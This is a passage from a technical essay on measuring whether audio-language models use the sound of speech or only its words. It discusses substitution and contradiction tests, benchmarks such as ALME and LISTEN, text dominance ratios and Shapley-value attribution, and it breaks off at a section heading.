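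The agent chooses from a menu of software commands, called tools, and fills in the details. A program compares the choice with the correct one and gives 1 point for a full match, part of a point for an acceptable alternative, and 0 otherwise. Mangla tested 28 systems from 11 vendors, including nine commercial agents built for live conversation. The main analysis uses 206 audio versions that contain a cue, such as the beeping monitor.

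Mangla also ran each system on a "text twin", the exact transcript in place of the audio, to measure how well the system does from the words alone. The system's gain from audio is the difference between its scores on the audio and on the transcript.

That gain can still include effects of speech recognition. If noise covers the name of a drug, for example, the automatic transcript will contain an error that the exact transcript lacks, and this may prompt the agent to ask the caller to repeat the name. To allow for such effects, Mangla ran the same comparison on a words-only pipeline, in which Whisper transcribes the call and a text model chooses the action. The words-only null test subtracts the pipeline's gain from the system's:

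D = (system with audio − system with transcript) − (pipeline with audio − pipeline with transcript)

A system passes if D is significantly above zero after Holm's correction for multiple tests. The confidence intervals come from resampling whole scenarios. The following scores are invented to show how the test works.

| | Audio | Transcript | Gain | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words-only pipeline | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.02 | |
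| System A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| System B | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| System C | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

Systems A and B have similar scores with audio, but only A does better with the recording than with the transcript. B gains no more than the pipeline. C would probably pass despite its low score. This could be because it uses the sound, or because it often fails to act at all when it receives text.

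The real results included a case like C. Voxtral Small passed with a credit of only 0.23, but it chose a tool on 65% of the audio calls and 37% of the transcripts, so much of its gain probably came from acting more often. A stricter count avoids this problem by crediting a scenario only if the system acts correctly on every version. A system that uses only the transcript scores zero, because the correct actions differ between versions. Of the 130 suitable scenarios, Voxtral Small scored 2%, the words-only pipeline 5%, and the best system, Gemini 3.7 Flash, 35%.

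Of the 23 systems that could also take the transcript, 11 passed the null test, with D between 0.10 and 0.25. The 23 included seven live-conversation agents, only one of which passed. The median credit across all 28 systems was 0.34, the same as the words-only pipeline's.

The test assumes that switching from transcript to audio affects a system and the pipeline equally if neither uses the cue. A system that recognises speech better or worse than Whisper breaks this assumption. Mangla removed the seven versions in which noise covers a word, where differences in speech recognition should matter most, and all 11 systems still passed. For eight of the 12 systems that failed, the data were precise enough to place D within 0.10 of zero.

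The systems also err more often by following the words. They carried out the routine request in 41% of cases where the sound called for a protective action, and took a protective action in 12% of cases where it didn't. The benchmark causes part of this difference, because its words always suggest the routine action. With only transcripts, the 23 systems made these errors 54% and 13% of the time. For these systems, adding the sound reduced the first error rate by 12 percentage points and left the second unchanged.

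Mangla also asked most of the systems what was audible in each clip, to separate failures of recognition from failures of action. For the four leading systems, recognising every cue would add an estimated 0.04 to their credit, while acting correctly on the cues they recognised would add 0.28. They identified most cues but took the right action on only 62% of those they identified. All four reported the beeping monitor, yet three scheduled the disconnection and none put it on hold. These estimates are exploratory, and Mangla chose the four systems by their scores on the same data.

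Whether a system acts on a cue depends heavily on its instructions. On scenarios that state the rule linking the cue to the action, 18 of the 23 systems gained more from audio than the pipeline did, but only one did on scenarios that leave the rule unstated. The counts are not corrected for multiple tests, and the two sets of scenarios differ in other ways. Still, a tester who wants to know whether a model can use tone of voice should tell it what the tone implies.

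VoxParity's recordings are almost entirely synthetic, and 298 of the 309 scored clips use a single voice. Mangla recorded some human versions as a check, and Gemini 3.7 Flash gained about as much from audio with these as with synthetic speech (a difference of 0.03, 95% interval −0.06 to 0.12). Mangla was the only speaker and knew the hypothesis.

An automatic judge, working alone, approved 247 of the 309 clips as containing the intended cue. People also checked 61 clips, and the judge agreed with them on only 33%. In every disagreement, the judge rejected a clip that people accepted, so it may be too strict. The human comparison is also limited because it used only about 20 volunteers, one of whom gave 23% of the answers. The volunteers didn't see the written rules and were told that the caller's voice was what mattered.

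### Removing the words instead of the delivery

A low-pass filter does roughly the opposite of resynthesis. It removes all sound above a chosen frequency, which makes most words unintelligible but preserves the rhythm and much of the pitch and loudness. Chi, de Seyssel and Schluter (2025), in *The Role of Prosody in Spoken Question Answering*, set the limit at 300 Hz because most of the sound that distinguishes vowels and consonants is above that frequency. The filter also removes the breathiness or harshness of a voice, and it can remove the pitch when the voice of a child or a very excited speaker rises above 300 Hz. It is unsuitable for many telephone recordings because traditional phone lines carry little sound below 300 Hz, so the filtered clip would be almost silent.

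Chen and colleagues used the same filter in their sarcasm study (August 2026). To check that the words were gone, they ran a speech recogniser on the clips before and after filtering. The character error rate rose from 9% to 91% in English and from 14% to 154% in Mandarin. They then tested two Qwen models with five inputs: the transcript, the full audio, the filtered audio, and the transcript with each kind of audio.

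Neither model could reliably detect sarcasm from the filtered audio alone. Qwen3-Omni's F1 score was 22.2% in English and 14.3% in Mandarin, because it almost never answered "sarcastic". When the models also had the transcript, their F1 scores were only 1.0 to 3.7 points lower with filtered audio than with full audio. Chen and colleagues conclude that most of the audio's effect comes from prosody.

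The margins are too small to support this firmly. Full audio improved on the transcript alone by only 1.0 to 6.8 points, so a shortfall of up to 3.7 points could be a large part of the gain. The experiments also did not include a control that paired the transcript with a filtered clip from another item, which would have shown whether the correct clip's prosody mattered.

F1 also doesn't show whether a model's errors are false alarms or missed sarcasm. When Qwen3-Omni received full audio with the English transcripts, false alarms rose by 9.8 percentage points as a share of all clips, and missed sarcasm fell by 7.5 points. Its accuracy must therefore have fallen by about 2 points, although its F1 score rose by 2.7.

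A further experiment gives better evidence that the models respond to delivery. Chen and colleagues took sincere clips that the models had classified correctly, raised the pitch by 8.8% and lengthened the pauses. With the transcript unchanged, the models then classified 34% to 61% of the English clips as sarcastic, depending on the model and whether the audio was filtered. The models relied on prosody, but the cue they used was misleading because sarcastic speakers in the English recordings tend to lower their pitch.

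A model may also fail on filtered speech because its training data included nothing similar. Chi and colleagues measured this by training separate versions of a question-answering model on natural, flattened and filtered speech, then testing each version on all three. The model has to find the part of a spoken passage that answers a question, and it is scored from 0 to 100 on how much its choice overlaps with the correct part.

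| Training audio | Tested on natural | Tested on flattened | Tested on filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 36.0 | 30.0 | 10.6 |
| Flattened | 29.3 | 33.4 | 8.2 |
| Filtered | 9.9 | 9.0 | 18.3 |

White noise of the same length gave at most 6.0. The model trained on filtered speech scored 18.3 on such speech, while the model trained on natural speech scored only 10.6 on the same clips. The clips therefore contained useful information that the model trained on natural speech couldn't use, so its low score doesn't show that prosody is almost useless for locating the answer.

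## Replacing or contradicting the text

If replacing the recording barely changes the score, the model may be relying on the transcript. It may also be relying on neither source, because the question or another part of the item is enough to answer correctly. Replacing the text while keeping the recording helps distinguish these cases.

In the clinic example, the tester could change the transcript in three ways. Removing it leaves the model with only the recording and the question. Swapping in another caller's transcript, such as "Can I move my appointment?", keeps the format of the input but breaks the link between the text and the call. Adding one word, so that the transcript reads "I'm not fine" while the caller says "I'm fine", makes the text contradict the recording and changes nothing else.

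Irrelevant and contradictory text can give opposite impressions of the same model. *When Audio and Text Disagree* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduces MCR-Bench, a benchmark that pairs recordings with written descriptions and warns the model in the prompt that these may be true, false or irrelevant. Qwen-Audio-Chat answered 87.8% of questions about everyday sounds correctly with no description, 87.9% with an irrelevant one and 1.7% with one that contradicted the recording. The irrelevant descriptions still changed 12.7% of the answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On emotion recognition, six of the seven models scored 0.1% or less with contradictory descriptions.

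Wang and colleagues also report a "text influence rate" of 98.3% for Qwen-Audio-Chat with the contradictory descriptions. Their formula divides the number of answers that became wrong by the total number of items, but only 87.8% of the answers were right to begin with, so the figure must be a share of those right answers.

### Replacing each source in turn

The table compares SpeechCOMET, the translation scorer that Züfle and colleagues tested in all four conditions, with SpeechCOMET-XL, a version with a larger text encoder. It shows each model's score when both sources were real and the change in that score when one or both sources came from another item.

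| Model | Both real | Recording replaced | Transcript replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechCOMET | 25.8 | −1.4 | −17.2 | −17.8 |
| SpeechCOMET-XL | 34.4 | −0.3 | −30.6 | −30.2 |

Replacing the transcript causes nearly all of the performance loss in both versions. The larger encoder improved the ratings but did not make the model depend more on speech.

A milder change to the text supports the same conclusion. When Züfle and colleagues replaced the human transcripts with automatic ones, which had a word error rate of 24.4%, SpeechCOMET's score fell by 3.8 points, more than when it received the wrong recording. SpeechCOMET still had the correct recording, which contained the words the speech recogniser had got wrong, but it apparently made little use of the sound to correct the text.

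Züfle and colleagues started SpeechCOMET from a model already trained on text, which may have led it to ignore the recording. But this can't be the whole explanation, because two versions that never received a transcript also hardly used the recording. They scored 20.1 and 17.8 with the right recordings and lost only 3.1 and 2.4 points with the wrong ones, and neither loss was statistically significant. These models seem to have based their ratings mostly on the translation alone.

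Qwen2.5-Omni relied on the recordings. When it received only the speech and the translation, its score fell from 32.0 to 3.9 with mismatched recordings. Yet it usually gave the same rating to two translations that differed only in whether they matched the speaker's gender or prosody, so it was probably using little from the recordings besides the words.

### Masking words and shifting pitch

In an early study of this kind, *Masking important information to assess the robustness of a multimodal classifier*, Cohen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2023) trained a fusion classifier to sort acted dialogue into four emotions from the recording and the transcript. At test time they replaced some words with a placeholder or shifted the pitch of the voice up or down by a semitone. They also removed each input.

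| Change at test time | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Pitch shifted by a semitone | 73.8% |
| Adjectives hidden | 71.8% |
| Same number of random words hidden | 72.8% |
| Nouns hidden | 69.4% |
| Same number of random words hidden | 71.6% |
| Recording replaced with silence | 63.0% |
| White noise added to the recording | 57.5% |
| Transcript replaced with an empty string | 45.1% |

Hiding the adjectives lowered accuracy by 3.9 points. Hiding the same number of random words, as a control, lowered it by 3.0, so most of the loss came from having any gaps in the sentence. The paper reports each change as a percentage of the original accuracy, so its "impact" of 40.5% for the empty transcript is a drop of 30.7 points.

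The pitch shift is a smaller change than the masking. Shifting the voice by a semitone changes its pitch by about 6% and leaves the rise and fall intact, whereas masking a noun removes it completely. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the small effect of pitch could mean their change to the voice was ineffective.

They conclude that the classifier uses each input to make up for damage to the other. Hiding words did lower the fusion model's score less than it lowered the score of a classifier trained on text alone. But if each input were making up for the other, damaging both should lower the score by more than the sum of the separate losses. Hiding the nouns and shifting the pitch together lowered it by 8.5 points, almost the same as the 8.4 points that the separate losses add up to.

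The last three rows show the side effects of removal and noise. With an empty transcript, the fusion model scored 45.1%, while a classifier trained only on recordings scored 58.4%. The recordings therefore contained more usable information than the removal test suggests. Adding noise to the real recordings lowered the score more than replacing them with silence, even though the noisy recordings still contained the speech.

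### One contradiction per item

Billa used contradictions in a much larger test. His dataset, ALME, has 57,602 items in eight languages, made from clips of real speech lasting 1.5 to 8 seconds. In each transcript, a program changed a number, an adjective, a time expression or a negation. For example, a speaker says "his three daughters", the transcript reads "his two daughters", and the model has to choose between "three" and "two". In the prompt, Billa warns the model that the transcript may be incorrect and tells it to answer from the audio.

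The score is the text dominance ratio:

TDR = followed text / (followed text + followed audio)

A ratio of 0 means the model always followed the recording, and 1 means it always followed the transcript. Billa excluded unusable answers, which were about 1% or less of each model's answers. He then repeated the test with synthesised speech of the same words. For two models, he also replaced the recording with its automatic transcript, so the model had to choose between two texts. He gave the model the same advice as before about which to trust.

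| Model | Accuracy from audio alone | TDR, real speech | TDR, synthesised speech | TDR, transcript in place of audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.2% | 16.6% | 16.8% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 23.2% | 19.0% | 0.9% |
| Ultravox | 82.2% | 48.8% | 52.3% | not tested |
| Qwen2-Audio | 77.9% | 63.2% | 65.4% | not tested |

All four are old models by the standards of late 2026, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to current systems.

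The last column is the most informative control. It keeps the words the same but removes the sound, like the words-only pipeline in Mangla's null test. Gemini and GPT-4o nearly always followed the instruction when both sources were text, so a general failure to follow instructions can't explain their higher ratios with audio. Billa suggests that weighing speech against text is harder for models than weighing one text against another.

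The comparison is slightly unfair, because Billa excluded the 6.7% of items on which the speech recogniser got the crucial word wrong from the text-only baseline but kept them in the audio test. This can't explain the gap, because even if the models had followed the transcript on all of those items, their ratios on the rest would still be 10.6% for Gemini and 17.7% for GPT-4o.

Mishearing explains part of the ratio. Each item has only two options, so a model that mishears the crucial word picks the transcript's answer by accident. With only the audio, GPT-4o was wrong on 7.3% of the items and Qwen2-Audio on 22.1%. Roughly a third of each model's ratio may therefore come from mishearing rather than a preference for text. Testers should report accuracy from the audio alone next to any text dominance ratio.

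The rates behind these averages also differ widely between languages. Gemini followed the transcript on 8.1% of English items and 31.8% of Chinese ones, while Qwen2-Audio did so on 69.2% of English items and 50.4% of Arabic ones. The type of contradiction also matters. Gemini followed the text on 29.2% of items with an added negation but only 11.6% of those with a changed adjective.

Resynthesis lowered GPT-4o's ratio by 4.2 points, raised Ultravox's by 3.5 and Qwen2-Audio's by 2.2, and did not significantly change Gemini's. Some changes were larger within individual languages. GPT-4o's ratio fell by 10.7 points in Arabic, perhaps because the synthetic voices were easier to understand, and Qwen2-Audio's rose by 7.8 in English. A test that uses only synthetic speech could therefore be several points off in either direction.

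The order of the inputs may also affect which one a model follows. *Who Wins the Conflict?* rebuilt ALME's contradictions with synthesised speech and tested them with the audio first and with the text first. The models still strongly favoured the text.

### How the prompt changes the ratio

Billa tried four prompts with Gemini on the English and Japanese items. The ratio was 19.0% with the standard warning, 7.9% when the prompt told the model to ignore the transcript completely, and 3.8% when the prompt described the transcript as deliberately corrupted. Asking the model to transcribe the recording before answering raised the ratio to 33.0%.

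Billa takes this last result as a sign that writing out the words makes the model rely more on text. But ALME's standard output format starts with the answer. If that format applied here too, the model could not have written a transcription first, which may be a simpler explanation for the result.

A low ratio also doesn't guarantee that the model used the recording. In ALME's conflict trials, the right answer is always the option that the transcript doesn't support, so a model could reach a ratio of 0 just by rejecting the option that the transcript supports. A prompt that describes the transcript as deliberately corrupted encourages this.

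Billa's training experiment suggests that this can happen. He trained the language model inside Ultravox on a mixture of contradictory and matching transcripts, then tested it on kinds of contradiction not in the training data. The ratio fell from 49.4% to 25.5%, so the model followed the recording in about three-quarters of the conflicts. But its accuracy from the recording alone fell from 80.1% to 56.3%, where guessing gives 50%.

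Billa describes this as a trade-off between choosing the right source and understanding the audio. Another explanation is that the model learned to contradict the transcript. ALME's prompt includes the warning only when the transcript is wrong, so the model could be using the warning as a cue to contradict it. To check, the tester can attach the same warning to correct transcripts. A model that uses the recording will still answer correctly, while one that has only learned to contradict the transcript will start making mistakes.

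### Emotional words and emotional voices

The words in a recording can also contradict the way someone says them. *One Waveform, Two Stories* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from a conflict between the recording and supplied text, and warns that the mechanisms behind one may not apply to the other.

*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests both situations in emotion recognition. Its benchmark, LISTEN, has 7,939 multiple-choice questions. Some clips have neutral words in an emotional voice, some have words and voice that express the same emotion, and some are sarcastic lines whose words and voice express different emotions. The models received the transcript, the recording or both. The table gives the accuracy of two of the five audio models and the score from always choosing the most common emotion in the recordings.

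| Words and voice | Most common emotion | Gemini 2.5 Pro: text | Gemini 2.5 Pro: audio | Gemini 2.5 Pro: both | Qwen2.5-Omni: text | Qwen2.5-Omni: audio | Qwen2.5-Omni: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words | 16.9% | 96.6% | 34.9% | 41.7% | 85.4% | 34.0% | 19.8% |
| Same emotion | 26.5% | 38.8% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 36.4% | 36.6% | 38.6% |
| Different emotions | 39.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 42.6% | 34.0% | 38.5% | 39.1% |

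In the first and last rows, the text scores are not comparable with the others because the correct answers differ. When the words are neutral, the correct answer is always "neutral" if the model has only the transcript, but the emotion of the voice if it has the recording. Gemini's 96.6% therefore means only that it called most neutral sentences neutral. The audio and combined scores use the same correct answers, although the wording of the question differs between them.

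In the first row, adding the transcript lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy by 14.2 points, even though the recording already contained every word of it. The neutral written words apparently made the model rely less on the voice. Three other models lost between 1 and 4 points, but Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 6.8. Chen, Guo and colleagues conclude that current models largely "transcribe" rather than "listen", but Gemini's gain doesn't fit that description well.

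The sarcastic clips provide weaker evidence than the label "different emotions" suggests. Each condition has at most 381 questions, which gives a margin of error of about ±5 points, and most scores are no better than always giving the most common answer would achieve. The models also tended to answer "ridicule" or "frustration" when they had the recording, so their frequent mistakes about the specific emotion don't show that they followed the literal words.

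*DEAF* separates the two kinds of conflict more directly. In its first level, the words contradict the voice or background. The second pairs neutral words with a misleading prompt, such as "The speaker sounds very sad" for a happy voice, and the third combines contradictory words with a misleading prompt. On emotion, Qwen3-Omni's "acoustic robustness score" was 11.2% at the first level, 37.8% at the second and 0.2% at the third. On the speaker's age and sex, Audio Flamingo 3 scored lowest at the second level, with 15.0%, compared with 44.6% at the first and 43.4% at the third.

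These scores are hard to interpret because *DEAF* combines accuracy with "sensitivity", which is how often a model goes from right to wrong, or the reverse, between a clip whose sound matches the words and one whose sound doesn't. A model that follows the sound perfectly is right on both clips, so its sensitivity and its score are zero. A model that always follows the words is right only on the first clip, which gives it full sensitivity. Accuracy and the share of answers that match the words would be clearer.

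### Labels in place of listening

The same problem affects audio language models that researchers use to judge speech. The prompt for such a judge often includes extra text, such as another program's label for the clip, which the judge may simply repeat. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges by giving them wrong labels.

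In one test, the judges received the clip and a written description of it containing a transcript, acoustic measurements in words and a wrong label attributed to a specialist classifier. The table shows how often the judges still gave the right answer.

| Judge | Emotion: clip alone | Emotion: clip and wrong label | Language: clip alone | Language: transcript, no clip or label | Language: clip and wrong label |
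|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 47% | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-Audio | 29% | 0% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 35% | 0% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 13% | 5% | 36% | 47% | 64% |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 68% | 38% | 99% | 96% | 97% |
| Voxtral-Small | 17% | 0% | 3% | 99% | 72% |

Park and colleagues conclude that judges reject a wrong label when they can work out the answer from the audio, as most of them can for language but not for emotion. The fourth column of scores weakens this conclusion. A French transcript shows that the speaker is using French, so the judges could have rejected the wrong language without listening. (GPT-Audio can't run without audio, so a text version of GPT-4o took its place in that column.)

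A second test is better evidence because it supplied only the clip and a reference label. Gemini-3-Flash never repeated a wrong language label, wherever it appeared in the prompt, but it repeated wrong emotion labels 58% to 85% of the time. Audio-Flamingo-3 recognised the language of 99% of clips when it had no label, yet it repeated the wrong language 89% of the time when the label appeared as a hint in the scoring instructions. When the same label came before the question, it repeated the label only 7% of the time.

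Measuring a judge's accuracy can hide this copying. When Park and colleagues gave the judges the classifier's emotion labels without the clip, five of the six scored 80%, the same as the classifier. The best score from the clip was 68%. A developer who compared only these accuracies would choose the setup without audio.

### Which source wins and which source the model uses

A conflict trial measures which source determines the answer when the two disagree. The other source can still affect answers in ordinary use. Suppose a model gives the transcript 3 points and the recording 2. Each source adds its points if it supports "yes" and subtracts them if it supports "no", and the model answers "yes" if the total is above zero. The transcript determines the answer in every conflict, but the recording determines it when the transcript supports neither answer.

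| Transcript | Recording | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 5 | yes |
| yes | silence | 3 | yes |
| removed | yes | 2 | yes |
| no | yes | −1 | no |

When the transcript and the recording conflict, the model always follows the transcript, so its text dominance ratio is 100%. Replacing the recording with silence doesn't change the model's answers either, as long as the transcript contains the answer. But the model can still answer correctly from the recording alone, and it relies on the recording for every item on which the transcript gives no evidence. In the clinic, those items could be all the calls in which the words don't reveal whether the caller is distressed.

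Real models can behave similarly. *Beyond Text Following* (2026) tested five models with the same recordings and different text. The models gave the answer that the recording supported 97.9% of the time when any accompanying text agreed with it, and 18.0% of the time when the text contradicted it. With the contradictory text removed, they gave it 76.6% of the time. The models could therefore use most of these recordings, but the contradictory text usually overrode them.

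Image researchers have faced the same question for longer. In a standard test, they show a model the outline of one object filled with the texture of another and count how often it names each object. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) argues that such tests measure which feature dominates when the two conflict, not how much ordinary recognition depends on either. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) adds that texture is more prominent than shape in these pictures because it covers more of the image. Audio tests can have a similar imbalance. The words "I'm miserable" in a transcript are clearer evidence of an emotion than a slightly flat voice, so a model might have good reason to follow the transcript.

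The text dominance ratio can also mislead because it ignores answers that match neither the text nor the recording. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) describes the usual image score, which is the same kind of ratio with the same omission. Suppose one audio-text model follows the text in 60 of 100 conflicts, the recording in 20 and neither in 20, while another follows the text in 6, the recording in 2 and neither in 92. Both have a text dominance ratio of 75%, although the second rarely follows either source. ALME avoids this problem by offering only two options, but a test with more options should report all three counts.

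The tester can guard against most of these problems by running each item with matching text, with contradictory text and with no text, keeping the question and warning the same. *When Text Misleads* (2026) does part of this for spoken dialogue. It scores matching and conflicting items separately, and reports how often the model chose the wrong answer suggested by the transcript on conflicting items. A model that does well on conflicting items but worse on matching ones may have learned to discount transcripts rather than to use the audio.

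## What a drop, or no drop, does and does not show

Two hypothetical models each score 90% on a four-option test when the recording and the transcript are both real. The first can answer from either input, so its score stays at 90% when one is replaced and falls to the guessing rate of 25% only when both are. The second needs both inputs, so replacing either one lowers its score to 25%. Neither model relies more on one input than the other, but a tester who replaced only the recording would conclude that the first doesn't rely on sound at all and that the second relies on it completely.

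### One number per input

The Shapley value is a common way to divide a score between inputs. It comes from game theory, where it splits a team's winnings among the players. The tester starts with both inputs replaced, restores them one at a time and records how much each restoration adds. An input's Shapley value is its average addition over all possible orders. With two inputs there are two orders, so for the recording A and the transcript T,

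φ_A = ½ [v(A) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(A, T) − v(T)]

Here v is the score when the inputs in brackets are real, and ∅ means that neither input is real. In the first model, restoring the recording adds 65 points if the tester does it before restoring the text, and 0 if after. In the second model, the reverse is true. Averaged over the two orders, the recording adds 32.5 points in both models.

| | Either input is enough | Needs both inputs | SpeechCOMET |
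|---|---|---|---|
| Both real | 90 | 90 | 25.8 |
| Only the transcript real | 90 | 25 | 24.4 |
| Only the recording real | 90 | 25 | 8.6 |
| Neither real | 25 | 25 | 8.0 |
| Shapley value of the recording | 32.5 | 32.5 | 1.0 |
| Shapley value of the transcript | 32.5 | 32.5 | 16.8 |
| Interaction | −65 | +65 | +0.8 |

This result follows from two properties of Shapley values that *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) lists as advantages. The values must add up to the difference between the top and bottom rows, and inputs that contribute equally must get equal values. The inputs are interchangeable in both invented models, so each gets half of 65.

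The last row of the table gives the interaction, v(A, T) − v(A) − v(T) + v(∅), which shows a difference that is not visible in the Shapley values. The interaction is negative when one input can substitute for the other and positive when the inputs work only together.

For SpeechCOMET, the translation scorer, the interaction is small enough to summarise each input with one number. The transcript adds 16.4 or 17.2, depending on which input is replaced first, and the recording adds 0.6 or 1.4. Züfle and colleagues give a 95% margin of ±4.5 for the total drop of 17.8 but none for the single replacements, so it is unclear whether the recording's average of 1.0 differs from zero. The 8.6 also comes from a test with a wrong transcript, which may have overridden the speech. Removing the transcript would test more fairly what the model can do with the recording.

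Information theory has names for these cases. *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (2026) divides what two inputs reveal about an answer into redundancy R (what both reveal), uniqueness U (what only one reveals) and synergy S (what only the combination reveals). *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (2023) gives the equations that connect them to mutual information:

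I(Y; A) = R + U_A

I(Y; A | T) = U_A + S

An accurate transcript contains nothing that the recording lacks, so I(Y; T | A) is zero. By the matching equation for the transcript, U_T and synergy (S) are then zero too. If a model still needs both inputs, the cause is how it processes them. For example, a fusion classifier whose audio branch receives only pitch and loudness has to get the words from the transcript. Synergy is normal when the text is a question, because neither "What time does the caller want?" nor the call is enough to give the answer alone.

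Researchers studying the internals of language models have the same problem. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes two parts of a model that feed a third. If either part is enough, corrupting one changes nothing, but restoring one in a fully corrupted run brings back the answer. If the third part needs both, corrupting one changes the answer, but restoring one does nothing. A test that only corrupts or only restores therefore misses one kind of circuit. The four cells of a substitution test cover both directions.

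### Rival explanations

Each result of a substitution test suggests a conclusion about the model, but also has at least one other explanation that a further comparison can test.

| Result | Likely conclusion | Rival explanation | Comparison that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drop when the recording changes | The model ignores the recording | The transcript supplies the same evidence | Remove the transcript, then compare real and replaced recordings |
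| No drop when the recording changes | The model ignores the recording | The task doesn't need the sound | Use items that people can't answer from the text |
| A drop when the recording changes | The model used the sound | The replacement disturbed the model | Make the same replacement on questions that need no sound, and try a second replacement |
| No change under resynthesis | The model doesn't use prosody | The speech engine reproduced the prosody | Synthesise the same words in a contrasting delivery |
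| A change under resynthesis | The model used prosody | The model reacted to artefacts of synthesis, a new voice or missing background sound | Use a neutral human reading, or a new voice with the original delivery |

If performance doesn't drop when the transcript is removed, the model can use the recording, but it may be relying on the spoken words rather than the sound of the voice. For example, when a caller says "I'm really upset" in a shaking voice, the words alone may be enough for the label "distressed". A call in which the caller says only "I'm fine" in the same shaking voice would test whether the model uses the tremor.

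In some tasks, a model can rely on an input and still show no drop when that input is replaced. Parcalabescu and Frank point this out for models that judge whether a caption fits an image, and the same applies to a model that checks whether a transcript matches a recording. If the two don't match, the right answer is "no", and it is still "no" after the tester swaps in another recording, so a model that compares them perfectly scores 100% both times. The test does detect this reliance when the original pairs match, because the same model, scored against the original "yes", falls from 100% to 0% when the recording changes.

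A model may recognise a cue and still give the same answer. Mangla estimated that four leading voice systems lost far more credit by choosing the wrong action than by failing to recognise a sound.

Performance may drop because the replacement creates a combination of inputs that the model never met in training. Hooker and Mentch (2019) describe this problem for tabular data in *Please Stop Permuting Features*. If a model's inputs include sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men, and the model has to extrapolate. In a simulation with ten inputs of known weight, they made two inputs correlate strongly and used shuffling to rank the inputs by importance. For random forests and neural networks, those two ranked above three others with the same weight, and often above one with a larger weight. When no inputs correlated, the rankings were correct.

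Words and tone of voice also correlate, so mismatched audio may exaggerate a model's reliance on sound. One remedy Hooker and Mentch discuss is to draw the replacement from values that fit the other inputs, such as a recording of another caller who also says "I'm fine". The test then measures reliance only on the part of the voice that the words don't predict. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) extends the criticism to methods based on Shapley values and proposes restricted shuffles that stay closer to the original data.

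Questions that need no sound show how much a replacement disturbs the model. Phi-4-Multimodal lost 3.8 points on MMAU-Pro when Kumar and colleagues replaced the recordings with noise, and 4.4 points when Li and colleagues added audio noise to written science questions. The second drop can't come from missing evidence, and the first is no larger. The comparison is rough, because the science questions originally had no audio, and switching from silent audio to noise lowered the score by only 1.9 points. A proper control would make the same replacement on both kinds of question. If scores fell by 20 points on questions about the sound and 3 on the others, about 17 points would come from the lost evidence.

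Even when a drop does come from the sound, it doesn't show how the model used the sound. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that when activation patching changes a model's average behaviour, this doesn't show that the patched part was necessary for a particular answer, or that no other part could have had the same effect. Likewise, a clinical model whose accuracy falls when recordings are swapped for those of other callers may have used the tremor in the voice, the length of the call or background noise from a waiting room.

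If a model's answer doesn't change when the speech is resynthesised, the model may still rely on prosody. Text partly predicts prosody, as Wolf and colleagues found, so a speech engine can put back some of what the tester meant to remove. A tester can check for this by using delivery that doesn't match the words, such as a cheerful reading of "I lost my job today". If the answer still doesn't change, and listeners can hear the difference, the model probably doesn't use that aspect of delivery for the task.

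If a model's results change when synthesised speech replaces the original recording, a neutral human reading can show whether the artificial sound is responsible, but it also introduces a different voice and room. Keeping the original delivery in a new voice separates those effects from the effect of prosody.

### Averages over different items

The average change in accuracy can be zero even when the sound has large effects, if those effects are in opposite directions. Suppose that in 1,000 clinic calls, hearing the voice makes the model's answer right for 100 callers who play down their distress and wrong for 100 whose voices always shake. Replacing the recordings then leaves accuracy unchanged, even though it changes 200 answers, an influence rate of 20%. Scoring the two groups separately would show both effects, if the tester defined the groups before looking at the results.

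Sorting items by their results is less reliable. Foo and colleagues label an item "audio-harmful" if a model gets it right without the recording and wrong with it. On the MMAR benchmark, an average of 30.4% of items needed the audio, and the published accuracies imply that about 8% were "audio-harmful". The models got 43.5% of the questions wrong with the recordings. If they guessed among four options without the recordings, they would get a quarter of those right, or about 11% of the benchmark, so lucky guesses could account for all the "audio-harmful" items.

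Differences between question types are firmer evidence. On the multiple-choice part of MMAU-Pro, removing the audio lowered the eight models' scores by 14.0 points on average. The drop was 24.7 points for questions about speech and 2.9 for questions about environmental sounds, so the average does not represent either type.

The drop for one kind of sound can differ between benchmarks. Without the audio, the same eight models lost 25.6 points on MMAU's questions about environmental sounds, almost nine times as much as on MMAU-Pro's. With the recordings, they scored 72.8% on MMAU but only 44.5% on MMAU-Pro. The models may have been unable to use the sound on MMAU-Pro's harder questions, so the small drop there does not show that they ignore environmental sounds in general.

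Mangla found a similar split within emotional cues. When the four leading systems recognised acute alarm, such as panic or gasping, they followed the words rather than the emotion on only 6% of calls, compared with 52% when they recognised quieter states such as confusion or resignation. A single figure for reliance on emotion would therefore mislead anyone planning to use these systems with quiet, confused callers.

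The choice of replacement affects the result as much as the choice of items. Parcalabescu and Frank describe two studies of image-and-text models that reached opposite conclusions. Gat and colleagues exchanged inputs between items and found that text mattered more, while *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?* removed parts of the input and found that images mattered more. Parcalabescu and Frank suggest that the studies disagreed because they used performance scores. But the second study tested how well models filled in missing words and image regions, and the two had only one model in common, so both may be right about what they tested. A substitution result should therefore name the model, task, prompt and replacement. Another tester can check the claim that "swapping recordings between callers changed 12% of this model's distress labels", but not the claim that "the model is 12%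 reliant on audio".

### Replacing an input or retraining without it

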